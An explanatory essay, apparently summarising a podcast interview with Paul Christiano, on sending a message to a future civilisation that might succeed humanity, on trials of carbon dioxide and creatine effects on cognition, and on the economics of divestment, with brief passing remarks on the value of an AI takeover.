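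A commenter under the follow-up post calculated that a one-metre sphere of magnetite, a cheap iron ore, would change Earth's magnetic field by more than 10% at a distance of 100 metres. This is about 100,000 times too high, because the commenter used a value for magnetite's susceptibility, its response to a magnetic field, that was a million times the real one. The true change is at most two parts in a million, about a hundredth of the smallest change that 1930s instruments could detect.

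The idea still works after the correction, because iron ore is cheap. A sphere just under the surface would need a radius of about 11 metres for those instruments to detect it from an aircraft 200 metres overhead. That is nearly 30,000 tonnes of ore, or about $3 million at $100 a tonne. But erosion would destroy a sphere that shallow long before the end of the wait. A sphere 500 metres down would need about 1.2 million tonnes, which would cost $120 million, excluding digging. Since nobody knows when the successors will arrive, the senders might need several beacons at different depths. The commenter also noted that the district is already full of magnetite, so the beacon must look artificial. One suggestion was a spiral a kilometre wide.

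Radioactive material is another possible beacon. In Gabon, scientists identified a natural nuclear reactor about 2 billion years old from its unusual isotopes. Finland's nuclear waste repository at Onkalo, 420 metres down in granite, might leave a similar trace, and its tunnels already exist.

Turchin and Denkenberger prefer the Moon, whose surface changes far more slowly than Earth's. They would bury the message near a pole and draw a large geometric figure around it with trenches or small craters. Landers that other people are already sending could carry the message as a small extra load, which would save money.

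The disadvantage is that the successors must be able to reach the Moon. Humans first walked on it about 360 years after they invented the telescope and 24 years after they built nuclear weapons. If the successors developed at the same pace, they would reach the message too late for Christiano's 1900 target and for some of its warnings, but still early for a warning about AI. Christiano was willing to relax the target to a civilisation like that of the 21st century, which a message on the Moon would meet.

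A satellite would be easier to reach, but dust and small meteorites would wear it down. One commenter estimated that a lead ball big enough to last would weigh 350 tonnes and cost $3.5 billion to launch. Even at the lower launch price another commenter quoted, it would cost about $1.2 billion.

### Being understood

Wiblin's main objection was that lizard people won't speak English. His example was a warning that experts drafted for nuclear waste sites to stop people in the distant future from digging there. It includes the line "This place is not a place of honor". Wiblin thought readers would take the site for a religious one and become so curious that they would dig it up. Christiano's message, however, is meant to be dug up, so this curiosity would help.

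Christiano replied that deciphering a library is a different problem from deciphering a sign. Someone who walks past a sign has only a few words and little reason to spend years on them. The successors would have perhaps 100 million words from a civilisation more advanced than their own, and he expected deciphering them to become their most important academic project. He imagined a lexicon of 10,000 concepts, each with 100 pictures, 100 sentences and 100 attempts at a definition. The senders could also try 100 different ways of building up a shared language, including any that a fourth-grader might suggest.

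Work on lost scripts supports Christiano's view that more text makes a message easier to decipher. Scholars deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, without a bilingual text because they had thousands of tablets to compare. They have not deciphered the Indus script, partly because most of its inscriptions are only a few signs long. But Linear B turned out to record an early form of Greek, a language scholars already knew, and its writers were human. No one has deciphered a text by another species. Christiano conceded that humans might find his lexicon easy only because they share so many concepts. He was more hopeful about explaining technology than philosophy.

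Pictures may be the best way to start communicating. A simple image can be written as a string of dots to be divided into rows of equal length, and a reader can try different lengths until the lines in the picture join up. It is harder to work out what the picture is for. Wolfram (2018), in *Showing Off to the Universe*, considered what to put on beacons that last for billions of years, and called this a philosophical problem that is in some ways unsolvable.

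The successors might also not care about our remains. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?*, argues that the systematic study of old artefacts is almost unique to the modern West. Christiano's reply depends on the successors being curious, and if Landau-Taylor is right, even human successors might not be. A landmark in an iron deposit avoids part of the problem, since miners could find it without looking for artefacts. A reader who understands a warning may still ignore it, which affects G more than U.

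Storage is the easiest part. Turchin and Denkenberger describe discs of tungsten in silicon nitride that, judging by heat tests, should last at least a million years at room temperature and perhaps vastly longer. The discs hold about a gigabyte per square centimetre, but their marks are about 100 nanometres across, too small for readers with the technology of 1900 to see with an ordinary light microscope. Marks ten times as wide would be visible, but would reduce the density to a hundredth. Christiano's lexicon needs a million pictures, which would take a little over a gigabyte if each were a simple drawing of 100 by 100 dots. That is more than ten times his 100-megabyte target, but even with the wider marks it would fit on a plate about 11 centimetres square.

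### Whether successors are worth helping

The formula gives a good future for the lizards the same value as a good future for humans. Christiano would prefer humans to have that future, but he would be pretty happy for the lizards to take over, even though they would want very different things. Part of his reason is that some arguments in decision theory favour being kind to agents with other values. Wiblin wasn't sure humans were better at all, since they are just one of the civilisations that might have evolved.

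Christiano extends some of this goodwill to machines. He guessed that a random unaligned AI doing its own thing with the universe would be about half as bad as extinction: much worse than the best outcome, but much better than an empty universe.

Christiano rejects moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. He doubts that all sufficiently careful thinkers, including other species and AIs, would reach the same moral conclusions, as a realist might hope. He therefore has to ask how much he values conclusions that humans wouldn't reach. He cares about where human values would end up after long reflection and growth. He doesn't think that every conclusion is equally fine, or that people should simply keep their current values. He admits that an anti-realist has trouble saying what makes such a process go in the right direction, but thinks the realist's use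 of the word "good" hides the same difficulty.

These judgements affect how bad human extinction would be. If lizards survive, have an even chance of building a civilisation, and would do about as well as humans, then half of the expected value of the future is delayed rather than lost. By Christiano's 2019 numbers, a plague that killed all humans but spared the lizards would be about as bad as a takeover by a random AI. In 2021 he thought a complete failure of alignment would lose nearly everything, which would make the takeover much worse than the plague.

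Others are less positive about what might replace humanity. *Forethought's Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI creates a future of almost no value, even if the AI keeps some humans alive the way humans keep pandas. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that a non-human civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might do worse with space than humans would. Some people who care mainly about preventing suffering are more pessimistic. *Center on Long-Term Risk's How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* argues that most civilisations that colonise space, including human ones, would spread suffering. On that view, a message that helps the lizards survive could do harm.

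### What became of the idea

Christiano offered between $100 and $10,000 for significant contributions to the problem. By the time of the interview, he had held a few brief conversations about landmarks, but nobody wanted to run the project, and he didn't think it was ready for major funding. He suggested first checking whether a landmark could work, then spending a few months on the contents, and deciding after about six months whether the project was a good deal. Wiblin invited interested listeners to email him. There is no public sign that anyone has taken on the project since.

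Turchin and Denkenberger instead want to send human DNA along with the data, so that the successors can bring humans back in return for what they learn, though nothing would oblige the successors to do so. They found only two existing projects that planned for a non-human civilisation: Lunar Mission One, which was short of money, and the Arch Mission, which had sent a disc of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels into orbit around the Sun.

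More recent messages are meant for other readers. Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) addresses future AI systems and gives them reasons to preserve humanity. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message to other planets, and cites Christiano on whether humans should listen to messages from aliens.

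## Carbon dioxide, creatine and divestment

Wiblin asked whether Christiano had any other neglected ideas. Christiano suggested testing things that might affect how well people think, including carbon dioxide in stuffy air and the supplement creatine. The tests would cost a tiny fraction of the $100 million he expected the message to need. He asked listeners to keep his views on these subjects separate from his views on AI, because here he was only speculating.

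### Carbon dioxide

People breathe out carbon dioxide, so it builds up in closed rooms. Outdoor air contains about 400 parts per million (ppm), a badly ventilated bedroom or classroom can pass 2,000, and the American limit for an eight-hour working day is 5,000. Engineers had long used the gas as a sign of poor ventilation but assumed the gas itself was harmless at these levels.

Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, tested that assumption on 22 people, mostly students, in an office-like room in Berkeley. Each person spent two and a half hours at each of 600, 1,000 and 2,500 ppm, all on one day and in varying order. The researchers kept the supply of fresh air constant and added pure carbon dioxide, so that only the carbon dioxide level changed. Participants took the Strategic Management Simulation, a test that puts people in charge of an imaginary situation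 for an hour and a half and scores their decisions on nine scales. Neither they nor the person giving the test knew the carbon dioxide level.

On seven of the nine scales, scores were 11% to 23% lower at 1,000 ppm than at 600, and 44% to 94% lower at 2,500. The number of strategic actions fell from 27.2 at 600 ppm to 1.7 at 2,500. Measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores at 600 ppm, the drops were about 0.5 to 1.5 at 1,000 ppm and 1.4 to 5.2 at 2,500. On an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a drop of five standard deviations would take an average person from 100 to 25. Satish and her colleagues admitted that some of their effects "almost defy credibility" and asked for replications.

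In *Associations of Cognitive Function Scores with Carbon Dioxide* (2015), Allen, MacNaughton and colleagues had 24 office workers do their normal jobs in a laboratory in Syracuse, New York, for six full days. On some days the researchers added pure carbon dioxide while keeping ventilation high. Average cognitive scores were 15% lower at about 945 ppm than at about 550 ppm, and 50% lower at 1,400 ppm.

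This is less independent than it looks, because Allen's team used the same test and included Satish. Everyone also had the high level on the same day, so any other difference about that day would look like an effect of the gas. The team repeated the clean-air day and got almost the same scores, which suggests that days didn't differ much by chance, but it didn't repeat the day at 1,400 ppm.

Christiano had doubted the 2012 result for years. In *What is up with carbon dioxide and cognition?* (2016), he offered $500 for the best public analysis of the question. He had noticed that the carbon dioxide level in his room varied between 500 and 1,500 ppm depending on whether he opened the windows. The writer Gwern Branwen won with a literature review that raised two doubts. First, if the brain were short of oxygen, a person sitting at a desk could breathe a little more. Second, people shut their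 windows in bad weather, so if carbon dioxide had a large effect, weather should affect mental performance a lot, but studies had found only tiny effects.

By 2019 Christiano knew of a close replication and a looser one funded by a group that works on ventilation. He still thought the effect almost certainly wasn't that large. In the transcript by Wiblin and Harris, he says that if the results were right, the stuffiest bedroom in his last house would have lowered Berkeley students' performance by a full standard deviation, and he and Wiblin must be at least a third of a standard deviation dumber in the room where they were recording. People who believed this would take a closed window as seriously as lead poisoning, and nobody does. The tiny p-values didn't reassure him, because a p-value can make chance an unlikely explanation but is no evidence against a fault that every study shares, such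 as an unreliable test. He wanted to see the effect for himself, since almost any test should detect something so large and so quick.

Other trials mostly support him. In *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition*, Scully, Basner and colleagues (2019) tested 22 people, chosen to resemble astronauts, at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The participants took the same decision test and a separate set of ten mental tests at 600, 1,200, 2,500 and 5,000 ppm. Scores on eight of the nine decision scales fell at 1,200 ppm. But at 2,500 only two scales differed from the baseline, and both were better. At 5,000 one was better and one was worse. The ten other tests showed no clear pattern. If carbon dioxide impaired people at 1,200 ppm, it should also impair them at 5,000, so the drop at 1,200 probably has another cause.

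Scully and colleagues also describe a Navy trial in which 36 submariners took the decision test at up to 15,000 ppm and did no worse than at 600 ppm. Submariners may have adapted to bad air. *Submarine Indoor Air Quality and Crew Health*, a December 2025 review, raises both this possibility and the effects of other pollutants. Adaptation doesn't explain the NASA result as easily, because those participants didn't live in submarines or spacecraft.

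In *Eight Hundred Slightly Poisoned Word Games*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared his scores in 800 three-minute word games with the carbon dioxide level in his room, which ranged from 445 to 3,208 ppm. The correlation was 0.001, and a true correlation above about 0.07 would probably have shown up in that many games. However, he didn't set the levels at random, and finding words in a grid may not need the same abilities as making strategic decisions.

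The newest trials used much higher levels. Shimazaki, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of in-car CO2 concentration on driving*, tested eight taxi drivers in a simulator and found more swerving, missed signals and collisions at 5,000 ppm than below 500, though eight drivers are too few to settle much. In *Effects of carbon dioxide on physical and cognitive performance* (2026), 15 people acted out an emergency walk back from a spacewalk while breathing air with up to about 40,000 ppm, 16 times the highest level in the Berkeley trial. They breathed almost twice as much air per minute, as one would expect from Branwen's argument, but covered about the same distance, and their output on a symbol-matching test fell by only about 5%.

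Stuffy rooms may still be harmful, because they also contain other substances that people give off, along with vapours from furniture, glue and cleaning products. Scully and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang in which students spent over four hours at up to 5,000 ppm. Pure carbon dioxide had no significant effect on them, but when the carbon dioxide came from people's breath and built up along with their other emissions, the students did worse at 3,000 and 5,000 ppm. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Ventilation on Intellectual Productivity* (2023) pooled five studies with 3,679 participants and found that people worked faster with more fresh air, though they didn't make significantly fewer errors. Wiblin had started keeping a window open at night because of the carbon dioxide studies, and the fresh air may still help him even if carbon dioxide isn't the problem.

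### Creatine

Creatine is a chemical that helps muscles and the brain recycle energy quickly. The body makes some, and meat supplies more. Athletes take it as a powder to build strength. Vegetarians get little from food, so researchers thought taking it might help them think better.

Caroline Rae and colleagues tested this in 2003 on 45 vegetarian and vegan students at the University of Sydney. Gwern Branwen's *Creatine Cognition Meta-analysis* gives the details. Each student took five grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six, with six weeks in between, and neither the students nor the researchers knew which was which. On Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, the students solved an average of 13.7 problems in ten minutes with creatine and 9.7 with the placebo. On a test of repeating lists of digits backwards, they scored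 8.5 with creatine and 7.05 with the placebo.

The published scores imply a gain of about one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, since the standard deviations on the Raven's test were about 4 problems. That is much larger than the figures given in the interview, where Christiano called the effect about a third of a standard deviation and Wiblin called it three IQ points, and it makes the result harder to believe.

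Christiano put the chance that creatine has a real effect in vegetarians at 5% to 10%. Trials in people who eat meat had been discouraging, and the known biology of creatine gave little reason to expect a large benefit. He was also generally doubtful of drugs and supplements that are supposed to make people smarter, because if a simple change to brain chemistry helped, evolution would probably have made it already.

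He could think of two good answers. Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, so a drug might help people pursue other goals, such as improving the world. Or a drug might make the brain burn more energy, which was a disadvantage when food was scarce but would suit people who now have too much of it. Wiblin was less hopeful because the body adapts to most stimulants within weeks.

Still, creatine is cheap, and even three IQ points for every vegetarian would be worth a lot. Christiano wanted just one pre-registered replication, in which the researchers commit publicly to their methods and analysis before they start. He offered on Facebook to pay for it, and someone put him in touch with a laboratory in Germany.

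Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues published the result in 2023 as *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, and thanked Christiano for the suggestion and the money. Their trial was the largest of its kind so far, with 123 participants, about half of them vegetarians. It used the same dose, six-week periods and two main tests as the Sydney trial.

The gains were equivalent to about 1 IQ point on the Raven's test and 2.5 on the digit test, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Neither was statistically significant, though the digit result came close (p = 0.064). Eight further tests showed no sign of a benefit, and vegetarians gained no more than meat-eaters. Participants reported side effects about four times as often with creatine as with the placebo. A gain of a few points remains possible, but the trial rules out one close to the 15 points found in Sydney.

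Christiano then offered odds of four to one against an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations, which is less than one IQ point. Those odds imply a 20% chance of such an effect. His 2019 estimate was 5% to 10%, but for a much larger effect. He was also willing to help pay for a larger trial that could detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Judging by the margin of error in the German trial, that trial would need roughly 1,700 people.

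Reviews of the earlier research can't replace such a trial. Branwen pooled four trials that used Raven's matrices and got an average gain of 0.43 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 1.03. He also knew that the average was too high, because a researcher had told him of two student theses on creatine with uninteresting results, and the university library hadn't kept either.

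A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen Xu and colleagues is more favourable. Across 16 trials, it found gains of about 0.3 standard deviations in memory, but none in overall cognitive function. The trials averaged only 31 participants, some of whom were ill, and Xu's team had moderate confidence in the memory result and low confidence in the rest. That same year, the European Food Safety Authority assessed a proposed health claim and concluded that the evidence didn't establish that creatine improves cognition.

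### Divestment

Many campaigners ask investors to sell their shares in companies that do harm, such as oil producers or tobacco firms. People in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, had mostly thought this pointless. If you sell your oil shares, someone who doesn't object to oil will buy them at almost the same price, and the company will have as much money as before.

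Christiano disagreed in *Analyzing divestment* (2019), a post on his blog, and explained why in the interview. The buyer of the divested shares ends up with more oil shares than they wanted, so their savings depend more on one industry. They will accept this only if they expect a higher return, so the industry has to pay a little more for its capital. The same applies to loans. If the meat company Tyson wants to borrow a dollar and you persuade its lender to lend to you on the same terms instead, Tyson has to find another lender, who will be slightly less keen.

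The effect is small, but Christiano's main point was that divesting can cost the seller even less. A simple model shows why. Economists often score a portfolio as its expected return minus (g/2) times its variance, where g measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Let s be the industry's idiosyncratic variance, the part of its variance that doesn't come from the market as a whole. Suppose an investor with wealth w sells x dollars of the industry to other investors, whose total wealth is W.

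The purchase adds x/W to the share of the buyers' wealth that is in the industry. The extra risk costs them (g/2) × s × (x/W)² for each dollar of their wealth. To hold the last of those shares, they therefore demand an extra return of

g × s × x/W

The seller also moves away from her ideal portfolio, by a share x/w of her wealth. Before the sale, she held just enough of the industry for its return to make up for its risk, so selling a single dollar makes almost no difference to her. The loss grows with the square of the sale, and over her whole wealth it comes to

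g × s × x²/(2w)

Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels g and s, leaving 2w/(W × x). If an industry has little risk of its own, other investors will replace almost all the money the seller takes out, but selling also costs her almost nothing. Because x is in the denominator, the ratio is highest for the first small sale.

Suppose an investor has $1 million and everyone else has $100 trillion. The industry is worth $5 trillion, or 5% of the market, so she starts with $50,000 in it. Suppose also that g is 3 and s is 0.04. That value of s means the industry's own ups and downs are typically about 20% a year. Multiplying the extra return by $5 trillion gives the industry's extra cost in dollars.

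| Amount sold | Seller's loss per year | Industry's extra cost per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.06 | $6 | 100 |
| $10,000 | $6 | $60 | 10 |
| $50,000 (everything) | $150 | $300 | 2 |
| $100,000 (half of it borrowed shares) | $600 | $600 | 1 |

The usual objection is still mostly right that other investors replace the money. Suppose the industry pays 8% a year for its capital and uses 1% less of it whenever the cost rises by 1%. If she sells $10,000, the industry ends up with only about $700 less.

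Christiano compared divestment with buying less meat. If demand, labour and capital for animal farming all fell by 1%, output would fall by about 1%, and each reduction would account for part of that fall. He guessed that divesting does more good relative to the sacrifice than giving up the last bits of meat, but not more than giving up the first. He thought it might even make sense to short the shares (sell borrowed ones) until one is $10 short for every dollar one would normally hold. In the model above, a position that large costs the investor $5.50 for every dollar it costs the industry, so it makes sense only if she thinks the industry is very harmful.

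Christiano suggested reducing the cost of divestment with a fund that offsets most of the risks of the poultry business. It would bet against the poultry company that treats animals worst and buy shares in a similar company that treats them better. People could put 0.1% or 1% of their savings into it and leave the rest alone. He preferred this to an ordinary ethical fund because of fees. If an ethical fund charges 0.1% a year instead of 0.074%, the investor in the example pays an extra $260, more than she loses by selling the whole industry herself.

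Christiano said that his analysis wasn't very careful and that the total effect would be much smaller than campaigners tend to assume. In their 2021 paper *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reached a similar figure for the total effect. They estimated that existing divestment had changed the affected companies' cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. Changing it by a full percentage point would require investors with more than 80% of all wealth to divest. But they drew the opposite conclusion from Christiano, recommending that investors keep their shares and use the votes that come with them.

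These results don't contradict Christiano's. If people with 2% of all wealth sold out of the industry in the example, the same formula would give a rise of about 1.2 basis points. No board would cancel an oil well over that, as Berk and van Binsbergen say. But the sellers would lose very little too, and one of the industry's thousands of projects may only just break even. Someone with $50,000 in an industry worth $5 trillion also has no real influence as a voter. Berk and van Binsbergen's advice is more persuasive for a pension fund that can win votes.

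Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue raise a more serious problem in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*. They found that polluting companies pollute more when their cost of capital rises. A company that is short of money tends to keep running old, dirty equipment for quick cash instead of investing in something cleaner. If so, divesting from such companies does harm, and a favourable ratio only means that the harm costs the investor little. The argument is weaker for companies such as cigarette makers, because most of the damage comes from the product itself rather than from how it is made.

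Instead of divesting, some investors buy shares in the companies they oppose, so that they'll have more money to fight the problem if it grows. Christiano's model leaves out this advantage. For someone who plans to give most of their money away, it could outweigh the small benefit of selling.

Divestment seems to work better when few others can replace the money. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that had stopped lending to coal companies, and found that companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close coal plants. This fits the formula, in which the effect grows as W shrinks, since only a limited number of banks will finance a coal plant, while anyone with a brokerage account can buy an oil share.
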